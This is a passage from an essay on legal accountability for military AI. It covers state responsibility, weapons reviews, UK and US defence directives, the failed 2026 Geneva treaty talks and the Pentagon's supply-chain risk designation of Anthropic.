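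Proving a breach is often harder, because harm alone is not enough. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to take precautions to protect civilians. If the army did all this and the drone still hit the van, the army may have broken no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach. State responsibility therefore does not fully close the gap left by failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. A treaty could close it by making states pay for such harm even without a breach, as some laws do for dangerous but lawful activities, though no such treaty covers military AI.

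States can also breach their duties before anyone dies. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. A party that buys targeting software and never reviews it has broken this rule, even if it never uses the software. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A state can also be responsible for knowingly helping an ally carry out unlawful strikes, for example by continuing to send it lists of targets after learning that nobody checks them.

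The remedies differ as well. A criminal court can imprison the release manager but cannot order the army to change how it accepts software. A state that has broken international law must stop the violation, repair the harm and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again. After the van's destruction, this could mean compensating the families and refusing any software update without a test report.

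The main weakness is enforcement. Families usually cannot bring such a claim themselves, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Iran took the *Vincennes* case there in 1989. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. American courts had refused the families compensation, and no court ever ruled on what had gone wrong.

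### Duties across the life cycle

If courts mostly act after people have died, rules that assign duties beforehand become more important. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain. It affirms that international law applies to the matters it governs throughout the life cycle of military AI. This counters the argument that the law of war concerns only the moment of attack. But the resolution is not binding and does not specify which duty a designer, buyer or commander has at each stage.

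British officials began to fill in these details in 2018, in a paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. They described "human-machine touchpoints", the places in a weapon's development and in the targeting process where people exercise control. Hughes took the idea of a political layer from this paper but thought the rest was too specific to British policy to serve as a general legal scheme.

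The Ministry of Defence turned the approach into internal rules in November 2024 with a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI from planning to disposal and makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use it. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to higher authority. If the van's army had followed such a rule, the acceptance officer would have had a superior whose job included asking why updates were arriving without reports.

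The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it, unless an exemption or waiver applies. It also requires realistic testing, a legal review and operator training. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive therefore assigns duties in Hughes's procurement, technical and tactical layers. However, it applies to weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

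Governments make these rules for themselves. A ministry can change or waive them, and a bereaved family cannot sue merely because an official ignored one. They are still useful in court, because a prosecutor who alleges that a commander "should have known" about a fault needs a standard for what commanders are supposed to find out. A written duty to read the test report provides one.

### The Geneva decision

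A treaty could make such duties binding on states. It would be negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer circulated a draft mandate in October 2026. It proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027. Later in October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls.

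The convention's review conference ended before dawn on 21 November. The parties failed to agree on a mandate for a binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on The Guardian. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

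States will therefore start drafting without having decided whether the text will be legally binding, and any one of them can block it. Hughes predicted in 2020 that they would not agree on a treaty, and nothing in the new mandate shows that prediction to be wrong. Even a binding treaty might change individual liability little unless it required states to create new crimes or give victims a right to claim compensation.

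### A supplier as a security risk

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic has raised the question of how much control a supplier has over a military system. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the Pentagon itself and by contractors in their Pentagon work.

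The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. It held that the Pentagon had acted lawfully under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

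On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

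A government can reasonably worry that a supplier could change or restrict a system soldiers depend on. Anthropic's reply also has force, since a company that states its limits openly during negotiations is not behaving like a saboteur. The appeals court had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not who would answer for a wrongful strike.

A supplier's control over its model could still matter after such a strike. A supplier that can alter a model already in military use has a weaker claim that its responsibility ended at delivery, and an untested change could put it in the same position as the van's supplier. But if the supplier had asked for a limit on how the military used the model and the military had refused, the supplier could fairly argue that the state decided to use it that way.
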